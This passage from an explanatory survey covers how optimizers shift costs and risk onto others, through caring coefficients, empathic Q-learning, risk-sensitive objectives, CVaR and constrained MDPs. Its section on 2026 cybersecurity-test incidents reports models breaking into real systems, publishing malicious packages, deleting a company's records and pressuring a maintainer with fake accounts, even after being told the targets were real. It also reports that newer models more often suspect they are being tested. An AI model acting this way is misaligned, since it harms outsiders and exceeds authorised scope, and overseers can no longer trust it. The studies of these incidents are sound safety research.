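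Each agent can also have its own caring coefficient. In another example, three agents want to reach an exit, and the shortest path crosses the garden of agent 2, which loses 20 points whenever someone walks through it. If agent 1 gives agent 2 no weight, it crosses the garden. With a weight of 1, it goes around. With a weight of 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence, which protects the garden but forces agent 3 to take the longer path too. The fence saves agent 2 only 20 points, but agent 1 counts them as 200.

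The main experiments use a grid world in which two agents each have to build a box, which requires wood, a hammer and the only key to the factory. When the first agent finishes before the second arrives, it returns the key if it gives the second any weight. At higher weights, it also carries extra materials to the factory and leaves the key near the door where the second will enter. The two agents' combined reward is highest at a moderate weight, because beyond that the first agent gives up at least as much reward as the second gains.

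The agents can also work at the same time. In this version, the first agent receives a share of the second's rewards as they occur:

| Weight on the second agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

Returning the key loses the first agent 1 point and saves the second 90, so the first agent will return it if it gives the second's points a weight just above 1/90. At weights above 1, it also lets the second agent use the key first, which moves 8 points from the first to the second without changing the total. The weight needed therefore depends on how much the agent gains from ignoring the other compared with the harm it does. In an earlier example, even a weight of one half was too small to stop an optimizer from moving a whole shock onto someone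 else.

These worlds are tiny, and the experiments supply the other agents' values. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that they don't explain how to obtain realistic values, and that different agents' rewards may not be on comparable scales. The added term can also give an agent a reason never to finish, if finishing would bring a penalty for what it has done to others. Alamdari and colleagues prove that this can't happen if every step gives the agent a negative reward, later rewards count as much as immediate ones, and some policy is certain to finish.

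### A gamble with someone else's outcome

An agent whose objective includes another person's average outcome can still gamble with what that person gets. Suppose a program assigns deliveries to a worker. Plan A pays the worker $100 a day. Plan B pays $200 or nothing, with equal probability, and saves the company $1. If the program's score is the company's saving plus α₂ times the worker's expected pay, plan A scores 100α₂ and plan B scores 1 + 100α₂, so the program prefers plan B however large α₂ is.

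The worst-case version in *Be Considerate* doesn't help here, because it guards against being wrong about what someone wants. This worker simply wants money, and the expected pay is $100 under either plan. Alamdari and colleagues also suggest a fairness version that counts only the agent who will be worst off. It also uses each agent's expected return, so neither version accounts for what happens to the worker on a bad day.

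The version that gives no credit for improvements penalizes some gambles. Suppose the worker could expect $100 at the start and the coin lands before the program finishes. The good result then counts as only $100 and the bad one as zero, so plan B gives up 50α₂ in expected reward to save $1. But if the coin lands after the program finishes, the final reward uses the worker's expected pay, which is still $100, so the program again prefers plan B.

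The original formula would work if the worker's value function included the harm from uncertainty. If an unpredictable income were as bad for the worker as losing $5 a day, plan B would be worth $95 to them, and any α₂ above 0.2 would rule it out. Someone would first have to find out how bad the unpredictability is for the worker.

### Imagining the other agent's place

Bussmann and colleagues make up for the agent's lack of information about others by using its own experience. Their method extends deep Q-learning, which trains a neural network to estimate the expected return of each action in each state. Empathic deep Q-learning adds a network that estimates a weighted average of the robot's expected return where it is and its expected return if it and the cat swapped places. A selfishness setting of 1 gives ordinary deep Q-learning, and a setting near 0 puts almost all the weight on the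 return from the cat's position.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that running into the cat has a value of 100 for the robot and 20 from the cat's position, while going around has values of 90 and 85. At a selfishness of 0.5, the average is 60 for running into the cat and 87.5 for going around, so the robot goes around. It runs into the cat only if selfishness is above about 0.87.

In the experiments, less selfish robots harmed the cat less often. They learned more slowly, but eventually found ways to survive without harming it. An ordinary robot that lost 100 points for harming the cat also did less harm, so a handwritten penalty can work when the designer has anticipated the harm. The empathic method also reduced side effects in another grid world, where a robot could hoard batteries that a person also needed.

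This approach needs less information than the one in *Be Considerate*, which requires the other agents' value functions, but it assumes that those agents resemble the robot. That assumption is reasonable for a dangerous fall, but it would fail for a robot that never sleeps and works next to someone's bedroom. The approach also has the same problem with gambles, because the robot values the other agent's position by its average return. The experiments assume that the robot always knows where the cat is, even when the cat is out of sight, and the method handles only one other agent at a time.

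### Security tests that reached outsiders

The robot's reward included nothing about cats, and the robot had no other information about what harms them. Language models learn from huge amounts of text about people and can often predict whether an action would hurt someone. Even so, in 2026 several models took harmful actions against outsiders while attempting cybersecurity exercises.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents involving the company's Claude models. The models were doing exercises in which they had to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target. According to the prompts, they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected, and they broke into real systems. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and then used leaked credentials to enter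 a company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's and deleted some of its records.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found similar behavior in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 122 runs with seven models. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. These came from nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, the model tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

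In both sets of tests, the models imposed risk on outsiders to complete their tasks. Nobody measured how much less predictable the outsiders' outcomes became, or whether the models' own results became steadier, so these cases aren't evidence of a variance transfer. The expected cost to outsiders almost certainly rose as well, since they had nothing to gain.

The models chose these actions under conditions that people had set. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and both organizations ran the models without the usual safeguards against cyberattacks. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt also made the exercise look impossible to solve within its limits. The prompt can't fully explain the behavior, because the model sometimes behaved this way with correct instructions.

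### Knowing about someone without giving them weight

The models' written reasoning often described the outsiders as part of a simulation. If the models attacked because they lacked information, supplying it should have stopped them. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the attack on the software project without internet access.

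During a long task, a model periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary and continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. These included a warning that the attack would have consequences for real people and a statement that the maintainer was not an authorized target. The researchers then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, and separately asked it about the situation.

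With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but the attack rate didn't fall. With all 16 clarifications, the model continued in every one of 25 runs, where "continuing" includes preparing a further attack. The number dropped to 3 of 25 only when the researchers also added a section that told the model not to attack.

The formula in *Be Considerate* separates what an agent knows about others from how much weight it gives them. New information about others can change V, their estimated prospects, but if their weight, α₂, is zero, no change in V affects what the agent does. In the box-building world, the agent that leaves with the key and the agent that returns it differ only in α₂, and can have the same information about the second agent.

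A language model has no such coefficient to look up, so we have to infer how much weight it gives other people from what it does. Mythos 5's answers show that it could work out that the maintainer was real, but its actions suggest that this fact had little influence compared with finishing the task. The prohibition worked much better than the facts, even though one of the facts already implied the prohibition.

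Whether Mythos 5 "knew" during the attack is still debatable. The replay was a simulation, although the model considered in only 9% of runs whether its tool results were simulated. In its reasoning, the model also often called the maintainer simulated, for poor reasons. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. As the attack went on, it answered more often that the maintainer was simulated, even though the evidence mostly pointed the other way.

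Anthropic found a similar bias in the incident with the malicious package. When Mythos 5 was shown the results of its actions one at a time, without the surrounding task, it judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, it had clearly described only about 1% as real. In replays, researchers made the surroundings look more real just before the model committed to its plan. This raised the share of replays in which it acknowledged that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it took the harmful actions about as often as without the change.

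One of Anthropic's results differs from AISI's. A single line stating that the host was live on the public internet stopped Mythos 5 from publishing the package by its original route in every replay, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. So information can sometimes change what the model does, and it isn't clear why AISI's 16 clarifications failed. Timing may be part of the reason. When Anthropic inserted a reminder about which systems were in scope, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% if it came three turns earlier. AISI's clarifications were in a summary that the model then worked from for many turns, but the instruction not to attack was in the same summary and usually worked.

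The other models in Anthropic's assessment responded to different changes to the exercise. Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise covered it. It attacked much less often when researchers added signs that it wasn't authorized to. An internal research model lost access to its assigned target and looked for others. When researchers gave it a way to end a broken exercise without penalty, it did so every time, within four turns of finding that its target was gone. The outsiders were still real, but the model no longer had to choose between attacking them and failing its task.

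Six of the seven models that Järviniemi and colleagues compared often continued the attack in situations where they answered that it would harm real people. But the result depends partly on the question. When asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

The institute also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the others in 8% or fewer. Two models never tried. Claude Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, while GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles and so might attack more often if attacking were easier. A low attack rate therefore doesn't always mean that a model gives outsiders much weight.

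Researchers haven't established where the low weight comes from. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusions let them finish a task, but they had no access to the training data. Anthropic had access and found no single cause. Biased reasoning appeared in some training runs but didn't become more common as training went on, and adding more training on good conduct reduced it.

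Anthropic's newer models attack less often. When Anthropic replicated the package incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The drop was even larger in AISI's scenarios, but the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that they were being tested, and they may behave worse when they don't.

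## Risk-sensitive objectives and the question of whose risk they count

A program that counts only a worker's average pay will make that pay less predictable if doing so saves its company a dollar. Risk-sensitive objectives, the obvious fix, penalize the spread or the bad tail of outcomes as well as their mean, but the usual versions consider only the optimizer's own outcomes. Making such an optimizer more averse to risk therefore gives it more reason to shift its risk to someone else.

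### Three ways to penalize risk

The simplest form adds a multiple of the variance to the mean cost:

E[C] + λ × Var(C)

Here C is the cost, E[C] is its average, and λ sets how much the optimizer will pay to avoid variance.

Entropic cost takes an exponential of each cost before averaging, so that large costs weigh much more than small ones. A logarithm then turns the result back into units of cost:

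(1/β) × log E[e^(βC)]

A larger β means more risk aversion. When β is small, the result is close to the mean plus β/2 times the variance. *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (Granados and Pacheco, 2026) uses this expansion to relate the two forms.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst fraction α of outcomes. If α is 20% and there are ten equally likely days, CVaR is the average cost of the two most expensive days.

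The table applies all three to three plans, each with ten equally likely days.

| Plan | Mean | Mean + 0.01 × variance | Entropic cost, β = 0.02 | CVaR, worst 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs 10 on nine days and 110 on one | 20 | 29 | 34.7 | 60 |
| Costs 30 on nine days and earns 70 on one | 20 | 29 | 25.5 | 30 |
| Costs 30 every day | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Variance penalizes a windfall as much as a disaster, so the first two plans score the same. They score differently under entropic cost and CVaR, but CVaR doesn't count the second plan's lucky day, so that plan scores no better than paying 30 every day. An optimizer using the variance penalty would choose the plan with the disaster over the steady one, but an optimizer using entropic cost or CVaR would not.

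### Training an agent to avoid risk

Reinforcement learning usually relies on the Bellman equation, in which the value of a state is the immediate reward plus the average value of the states that may follow. An agent can therefore learn from each step without waiting for the run to end, but risk penalties make this harder.

The variance of the total reward has no such simple equation, so most programs train a second neural network to estimate it. Errors in that network can make the agent erratic or too cautious. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (Panda, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids the second network. One of its methods penalizes an easily computed proxy for the variance, the spread of the agent's value estimates around their running average during training. In a case study on making superconductors, this cut the standard deviation of the agent's total reward by 63%. The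 paper's proof that training converges requires the penalty to be bounded but not to match the true variance, so λ may not have quite the effect its user intends.

Entropic cost keeps a version of the Bellman equation, but its exponentials can become too large to compute. With β at 1, a total of 1,000 requires e^1000, which exceeds the range of ordinary computer arithmetic. Granados and Pacheco have the network learn the exponent instead, and scale and clip its updates. When they trained a program to balance a pole on a cart, using the raw exponentials produced an optimal policy at only one of four settings of β, while their method worked at all four. *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026) adds the first Q-learning-style algorithms for problems where later rewards count less.

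The standard way to train for CVaR is to simulate many runs and improve the policy using only the worst ones. If α is 5%, this discards 95% of the runs, and the agent learns nothing from its successes. Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025), in *Return Capping*, keep every run but count any total above a cap as equal to the cap. They prove that maximizing the average capped total gives the best policy for CVaR, provided the cap is set at the right percentile of that policy's results. Nobody knows the right cap in advance, so the program estimates it during training.

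In one test problem, a betting game, the player starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets, each with an 80% chance of winning the amount staked. Staking everything each time gives the highest average result, about 268 tokens, but leaves the player with nothing in 74% of games. A player who wants to do better in the worst fifth of games has to stake less.

A designer must also decide whether to measure risk once, on the total for the whole run, or at every step. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) notes that an agent that controls only the risk of the total may still pass through very risky states. Controlling risk at every step makes the agent more cautious, sometimes excessively so. *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) adds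 that the step-by-step version can miss how results at different stages offset or reinforce each other. With risk measured on the total, however, a plan that was best at the start may not look best halfway through. *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning Based on Convex Scoring Functions* (2025) addresses this by letting the agent observe its accumulated cost so far.

### How a more cautious firm moves more risk

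All of these methods penalize risk in the agent's own total. To see what that does to other people, return to the firm and the more fragile party who split a shock with a variance of 100. Moving the shock used to be free. Suppose the firm now pays the other party 20 per unit of share moved, so moving half of the shock costs 10. The firm chooses the share a to minimize

k(1 − a)² × 100 + 20a

where k is the weight on its own risk. Setting the derivative to zero gives a = 1 − 0.1/k, or zero if that is negative. The other party's risk cost is 450a², as before.

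| Weight on the firm's own risk, k | Share moved, a | Payment to the other party | Other party's risk cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 16 | 288 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 18 | 364.5 |

At the lowest weight, the firm keeps the shock because moving it would cost more than bearing it. If a designer raised k to make the firm's software "safer", the software would move most of the shock onto someone it hurts far more than the firm.

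This doesn't depend on the squared costs. Let R(a) be any measure of the firm's own risk that always falls as a rises, and P(a) the price of moving a share a. Suppose the firm chooses a at weight k, and a′ at a higher weight k′. Each choice is the best one at its own weight, so

kR(a) + P(a) ≤ kR(a′) + P(a′)

k′R(a′) + P(a′) ≤ k′R(a) + P(a)

Adding these cancels the prices and leaves (k′ − k)(R(a′) − R(a)) ≤ 0. Since k′ is larger than k, R(a′) can't be larger than R(a), so a′ can't be smaller than a. A higher penalty on the firm's own risk therefore never reduces the share it moves, whether the penalty uses variance, entropic cost or CVaR.

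The proof assumes that the firm can reduce its risk only by moving the shock onto the other party. If a better forecast could remove the shock at a price of 15 per unit of share, a firm with k = 0.5 would remove 85% of the shock and move none of it, so a risk penalty would not harm the other party. The penalty does harm when someone else's time or income is the firm's cheapest protection, as it often is for a shop that can send staff home without pay.

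It also matters that the other party cannot refuse. *Risk Minimization and Optimal Derivative Design in a Principal Agent Game* (Horst and Moreno-Bromberg, 2018) models someone whose income depends on something like the weather and who sells parts of that risk to other people. The buyers differ in how much they dislike variance, keep that information private, and accept only offers that leave them no worse off. In one example with five types of buyer, the seller's measured risk falls from 1.52 to 0.23, and every type gains a little. Nobody who could refuse would accept the risk cost of 288 in the table above for a payment of 16.

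Penalizing both parties' risk fixes the problem. With k at 0.5, the firm's cost is 50(1 − a)² + 20a and the other party's is 450a² − 20a. The payment cancels when the two are added, leaving 50(1 − a)² + 450a², which is lowest at a = 0.1. Doubling the weight on the firm's risk now raises the share moved to only about 0.18.

### Limits on value at risk

Banks and regulators often limit a risk measure instead of adding a penalty to the objective. A common choice is value at risk, the loss that an investor has only a given probability of exceeding over a given period. In the plan that costs 10 on nine days and 110 on one, the cost exceeds 10 on only 10% of days. A 10% value-at-risk limit of 10 would therefore allow this plan, even if the bad day cost 11,000.

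In *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, Basak and Shapiro (2001) worked out what an investor with a value-at-risk limit would do. To illustrate with invented prices, suppose an investor has 100 to spend on claims that each pay 1 in only one kind of market. A claim costs 0.48 if it pays in a good market, 0.42 in a middling one and 0.10 in a bad one. The bad market has a 5% chance, so protection against it costs twice what it pays on average. The investor has logarithmic utility, so halving their wealth hurts as much as doubling it helps.

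The value-at-risk limit requires wealth of at least 90 with 95% probability. Basak and Shapiro's alternative is to limit expected losses by setting a cap, here 2, on what it would cost to insure against every shortfall below 90.

| Market | Chance | Wealth with no limit | With a value-at-risk limit | With an expected-loss limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 60% | 125 | 119.6 | 115 |
| Middling | 35% | 83.3 | 90 | 90 |
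| Bad | 5% | 50 | 47.8 | 70 |

To meet the value-at-risk limit, the investor gives up wealth in the good and bad markets to buy protection for the middling one. The bad market is the most expensive to insure against, and the limit does not depend on how much the investor loses there. As a result, losses become less frequent, but the worst loss gets larger.

The shortfall in the bad market rises by only about 5% in this example, and Basak and Shapiro's own figures are similar. Across the cases they calculate, losses in the worst states are 1% to 10% higher than with no limit, and often two to ten times as high as under an expected-loss limit. Because the value-at-risk limit makes disasters only slightly worse, the strongest argument against it is how much less it protects against them than an expected-loss limit does.

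Later models qualify the result. Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg find that investors who manage value at risk tend to make the market less volatile, but in some cases make extreme losses more likely. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013) find that the problem shrinks if prices can jump, because the investor then moves toward insuring against every loss. *On the equivalence between Value-at-Risk- and Expected Shortfall-based risk measures* (2020) finds that a risk limit makes complete default less likely for a financial company that cares only about its surplus. All of this is theory. Basak and Shapiro suggest that their model could explain the large losses of some banks and hedge funds in August 1998, but they don't test this.

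So far, the investor has only moved losses from middling markets to bad ones. An investor who can go bankrupt can also move losses onto other people. A trader who ruins a bank loses a job and perhaps a reputation, and the bank or its creditors bear the remaining losses. Armstrong and Brigo (2017), in *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management*, prove that in many standard market models, a limit on CVaR doesn't at all reduce what someone whose own losses are limited in this way can gain. This matters because the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, endorsed CVaR in 2012 and 2013 under its other name, expected shortfall.

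The actor can get around the limit by selling protection against extremely rare disasters. In these models, buyers pay far more for this protection than the odds alone justify, and the actor uses the proceeds to finance gains in every other case. The disaster barely affects the actor's own objective, since someone else bears most of the loss. It barely affects CVaR either. A one-in-a-million chance of losing a million adds only 20 to the average over the worst 5% of outcomes.

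Armstrong and Brigo propose a limit based on a second utility function, chosen by the risk manager, in which each additional unit of loss counts more than the one before. They show that in reasonable markets this limit restrains the actor, even if the function is only slightly curved. The limit works because the function includes losses that the actor will never have to pay.

### A calm total with swings inside it

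An objective that includes several people's risk still has to combine it into one number. Suppose two suppliers each need to sell 50 units a month to cover their costs. A retailer buys 100 units every month and tosses a coin to decide which supplier gets the whole order. The suppliers' total sales never change, so a penalty on the variance of the total is zero, even though each supplier sells nothing in half the months.

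A penalty on the total would also be useless in the shared-shock example. The two parties' shares add up to the same shock no matter how they divide it, so the variance of the total is always 100.

Biagini, Fouque and colleagues (2015), in *A Unified Approach to Systemic Risk Measures via Acceptance Sets*, explain when such a total makes sense. A portfolio manager can reasonably add up gains and losses, because a gain on one investment offsets a loss on another. Banks don't normally pay for each other's losses, so the same sum would make a financial system look safer than it is. One alternative is to add up only the losses. For the two suppliers, that sum is a shortfall of 50 units every month, compared with zero if the retailer splits each order evenly.

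Totals over time can also obscure swings. A worker's yearly hours may be steady while their weekly hours alternate between 15 and 35, which can make monthly rent hard to pay.

Measuring each party separately would catch both problems, but it can't show whether bad outcomes coincide. If the retailer instead tossed a coin to decide whether to order 100 units from each supplier or nothing from either, each supplier would face the same risk as before, but both could now go bankrupt in the same month.

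In finance, this is the reason for systemic risk measures, which assess a whole group of institutions together. One bank's failure can bring down others that it owes money to, and assessing banks one at a time misses this. In a version that Biagini and colleagues develop, systemic risk is the smallest total amount of cash that makes the system acceptable:

ρ(X) = the lowest m₁ + … + m_N for which Λ(X + m) is acceptable

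X lists the gain or loss of each of the N institutions, and m lists the cash that each receives. The function Λ combines the results into one number and can include damage that spreads from one institution to another.

The formula adds the cash before combining the results, and the order matters. Suppose A loses 10 and can't pay the 10 it owes B, so B can't pay the 10 it owes C. If each default also causes legal costs of 5, a fund that repairs the damage afterward needs 20. Giving A 10 at the start prevents both defaults.

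Adding cash to each institution before combining them also shows where the risk comes from. *Set-valued intrinsic measures of systemic risk* (2023) notes that this is hard to identify if regulators add capital only to the combined total. The amounts can also be used to rank institutions, since the one that needs the most cash is arguably the riskiest for the system. Several ways to divide the cash may be equally cheap, but *On Fairness of Systemic Risk Measures* (2018) proves that one class of these measures has exactly one best division.

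Biagini and colleagues also allow a lender to wait until it knows who needs the money. If the lender can move cash freely between institutions, including taking it from those that did well, the plain sum of gains and losses becomes the right measure. Similarly, the suppliers' steady total would be reassuring if the one that got the order shared the proceeds with the other. Without such an arrangement, nobody should treat one party's gain as covering another's loss.

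This approach applies only partly to employees or patients. The measure covers only the parties someone includes in X. It also expresses every harm as a sum of money, which is natural for a bank's losses but not for a worker's lost sleep.

### Too little data about the worst cases

Measures of the bad tail depend on rare events. A year of records for one employee contains 52 weeks, so the worst 5% is two or three weeks. A single illness or holiday could change that employee's estimate a lot. Pooling the records of 20 employees gives a steadier estimate but hides which employees had the bad weeks.

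Mortensen and Talebi calculate how much data a learning program needs when it controls risk at every step and can request unlimited simulated samples. For CVaR, their lower bound on the number of samples grows with 1/α², where α is the fraction of worst outcomes considered. Going from the worst 5% of outcomes to the worst 1% multiplies the bound by 25. The bound describes the hardest problems of a given size, so a particular application may need fewer samples.

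For entropic cost, the amount of data their guarantee requires grows exponentially with how far ahead the agent looks. Their formula includes the factor (e^(βH) − 1)², where H is roughly the number of steps that matter. With β at 0.1, extending H from 10 to 50 makes this factor about 7,000 times as large.

No finite amount of data can guarantee a good estimate of the absolute worst case. A plan that has succeeded in all of a thousand trials might never fail, or it might fail once in a million. The worst case differs completely between the two, and the trials can't distinguish them.

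### Choosing weights for people nobody asked

Penalizing everyone's risk also requires a weight for each person. In the shared-shock example, the other party's weight of 4.5 was given, but a real designer would have to estimate it, and the right weight may vary greatly among the people who bear the risk. Choice experiments like the one with call center applicants can help, but an average weight would be too high for some people and too low for others.

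In Horst and Moreno-Bromberg's model, the seller doesn't know how risk-averse each buyer is. The seller offers a range of contracts designed to make buyers reveal this through their choice. Someone who only finds out about a cancelled shift or a long wait after the fact makes no such choice, so the optimizer gets no information about how much it hurt them.

An error in the weight raises the joint cost more in one direction than in the other. If the designer sets the fragile party's weight ten times too high, the share moved falls from 0.1 to about 0.01, and the joint cost rises from 45 to 49. If the weight is ten times too low, the share rises to about 0.53 and the joint cost to 136. A designer who is unsure should therefore lean toward the higher weight. When the firm is the fragile one, setting the other party's weight too high is the worse mistake, so the designer has to know at least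 which party the uncertainty would hurt more.

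## Constraints, prices and protection for the people affected

A designer who can't put a price on an employee's lost afternoon can still limit how many afternoons a scheduling program may take. This limit is a stakeholder constraint, which the optimizer must satisfy no matter how much breaking it would save.

Reinforcement learning has a standard model for this, the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the cost of each action in each state, and the probabilities of the states that may follow. The constrained version adds a second cost, which someone else bears, and a limit d on its average:

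minimize E[own cost], subject to E[other party's cost] ≤ d

### How a limit becomes a price

Programs often solve this by minimizing a single sum instead:

own cost + λ × (other party's cost − d)

The multiplier λ acts as a price on each unit of the other party's cost. The program learns a policy with λ fixed, then measures the other party's average cost. It raises λ if that cost is above the limit and lowers λ if it is below, but never below zero. The program repeats these steps with the new λ until the other party's average cost settles at or below the limit.

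In the example of the firm and the fragile party who split a shock, the firm's risk cost was 50(1 − a)² and the other party's was 450a², where a is the share moved. This is what the firm does under different limits on the other party's risk cost:

| Limit | Share moved, a | Multiplier, λ | Joint cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.125 | 0.05 | 2.11 | 46.25 |
| 4.5 | 0.1 | 1 | 45 |
| 18 | 0.2 | 0.44 | 50 |
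| 450 | 1 | 0 | 450 |

The multiplier is also the rate at which the firm's cost falls as the limit rises. At a limit of 18, raising the limit by one unit would save the firm about 0.44 and cost the other party 1, so the limit is too loose. At a limit of 1.125, raising it by one unit would save the firm about twice what it costs the other party, so the limit is too strict. A designer who has guessed a limit can check the multiplier afterward to see how much weight the program gives the other party.

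These limits work because 450a² already includes the harm from uncertainty. The standard version of the model limits the average of some recorded cost, such as dollars lost. The other party's average loss was zero whatever share of the shock it bore, so every share would meet such a limit, λ would stay at zero, and the firm would move the whole shock onto that party.

### Limiting the bad days

A limit on the average can even lead a program to create variance. Suppose that in a slow season, each full shift costs a shop $10 more than the work is worth. Cancelling a shift avoids that loss but takes $100 from the worker. Shortening the shift takes only $10 from the worker but saves the shop 50 cents, because opening and closing take as long as before.

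| What the shop does | Shop's average cost per day | Worker's average loss per day | Worker's average loss over the worst tenth of days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full shift every day | $10 | $0 | $0 |
| Shorter shift every day | $9.50 | $10 | $10 |
| Cancels one shift in ten at random | $9 | $10 | $100 |

If the worker may lose at most $10 a day on average, the program chooses the random cancellations, because they save the shop 50 cents a day compared with shorter shifts and the limit does not distinguish between them. Such randomness is normal in constrained decision processes, because mixing two actions often lets the program reach a limit exactly.

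Changing the price the program pays for the worker's losses won't make it choose the shorter shift. If it pays λ for each dollar the worker loses, a full shift costs it 10, a shorter one 9.50 + 10λ, and a cancelled one 100λ. Cancelling is cheapest when λ is below 0.10, and a full shift is cheapest when λ is above it. A program that keeps adjusting λ will therefore switch back and forth between cancelling shifts and leaving them at full length.

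A limit on variance would rule out the random cancellations, but on its own it would allow the shop to cancel every shift, since a loss of $100 every day has no variance. A limit on the probability of harm could instead allow the worker to lose more than $50 on at most one day in 20. That would halve the number of cancellations but, like value at risk, it wouldn't limit how much the worker could lose on those days.

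A limit on CVaR depends on both how often bad days happen and how bad they are. If the worker's average loss over the worst tenth of days can't exceed $10, the shop's cheapest option is to shorten every shift. To train a program with such a limit, designers can use the fact that CVaR over the worst fraction α is the lowest value, across all thresholds t, of

t + E[max(loss − t, 0)] / α

For the shorter shifts, the lowest value is 10, at t = 10. For the random cancellations, every t from 0 to 100 gives 100. The limit on CVaR thus becomes a limit on the average loss above a threshold, and the multiplier method works again, with t as one more number to adjust. The penalty now applies only to the part of a loss above t. At t = 10, shorter shifts carry no penalty and a cancelled shift carries a large one, so the penalty can lead the program to the steady option.

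If losses build up over a week, the program also has to track each worker's total so far. Otherwise it would treat a worker's fourth bad day the same as the first. And it needs a separate limit for each worker, since a combined limit could hide one person's losses.

CVaR still treats a random cancellation the same as a day off that the worker has known about for a month, because both cost the worker $100. But the worker can plan around only the day off. A limit meant to protect people from surprises should therefore apply to changes made after the schedule is posted.

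Training can cause harm too. If λ starts at zero, the program's first policies give no weight to the worker, and the limit affects training only after the program has broken it. This is harmless in a simulator, but with a live roster it would be safer to start with a high λ and lower it.

### Adjusting a plan that is already optimal

Setting the limit is hard when nobody knows what protection will cost. No plan may satisfy a limit that is too strict, and a small change in the limit can greatly change the cost. *De-risking solutions to optimization problems* (Bienstock and Sisson, 2026) starts from the cheapest plan and looks for one with much less risk at a slightly higher cost, without setting a limit in advance.

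The main concern is concentration. In a shipping problem with about 417,000 variables, the cheapest plan used only about 150 of more than 10,000 possible combinations of route and time. The ten busiest combinations carried roughly 45% of the weight, so a single accident or blockage could have done a lot of damage.

The method minimizes

cost + Θ × estimated risk

where Θ is a price on risk. The estimate starts at zero, so the first answer is the cheapest plan. The program then finds where that plan is most concentrated. It adds a rule that the estimated risk can't be lower than a weighted average of the amounts in those places, with most of the weight on the largest. When it solves the problem again, the plan spreads out. This repeats until the estimate is close to the plan's actual risk, or until the plan is good enough. A complete list of such rules could be too long for a computer to handle,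 so the program adds only the ones that matter.

Bienstock and Sisson prove that, with one choice of settings and apart from small numerical errors, the method either finds a plan that has at most 60% of the original risk and costs at most 6% more, or proves that no plan can halve the original risk for 1% more cost.

In the shipping problem, the risk measure was the largest shipment on any route at any time, weighted by priority. The new plan cut this measure by a third and raised the cost by 8.3%. Under the new plan, the ten busiest combinations of route and time carried about 27% of the weight. The total weight shipped hardly changed, so the plan moved exposure from busy routes to quieter ones.

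Bienstock and Sisson also tested two large power grids, where the risk was heat in the transmission lines. One of their measures was the average over the ten hottest lines, which is CVaR across lines instead of days. In the simplified model that operators use to plan generation, this average fell by 52% on one grid and 40% on the other, while cost rose by 1.4% and 0.7%. When they applied the same rules in a more accurate model, the average fell by 34% and 21%, and cost rose by about 1% and 0.6%.

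None of these tests involved people, but a scheduling program could measure risk as the average burden on the ten employees it treats worst. The method would then look for a roster that is much better for them and only slightly more expensive, much as the race-aware objective for clinics shortens the wait of whichever group waits longest. A proof that no such roster exists would also be useful. An employer who says steadier hours cost too much could be asked for such a proof, although the proof would cover only the costs and rosters in the employer's model.

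Optimal plans also tend to meet their constraints with no room to spare, so small errors in the data can cause violations. In one test problem, a 0.04% error in a single number was enough to violate a constraint, and a 1% error made the plan miss the required value by 57.5%. The adjusted plan cost 1.1% more, and its worst violation from a 1% error was about 4%. Estimates of people's waiting times or travel costs are rarely accurate to within 1%, so a limit that protects those people needs a margin.

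### Taxes and subsidies

A Pigouvian tax charges whoever causes an externality for the harm it does. In the previous section, a firm that paid the fragile party 20 per unit of share moved 80% of a shock. At 90 per unit, which is how quickly the fragile party's harm grows at the best share, the firm would move only 10%. But setting the price at 90 requires knowing how much the shock hurts the fragile party. Predictability pay is a rough charge of the same kind, at a rate lawmakers choose.

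In *LOPT*, Hua, Gao and colleagues (2023) train a "tax planner" to find the tax rates that produce the highest total reward. The planner takes a percentage of each agent's reward, divides the proceeds among the agents as allowances, and can change each agent's rate at every step. The agents meanwhile learn to maximize their own reward after taxes and allowances.

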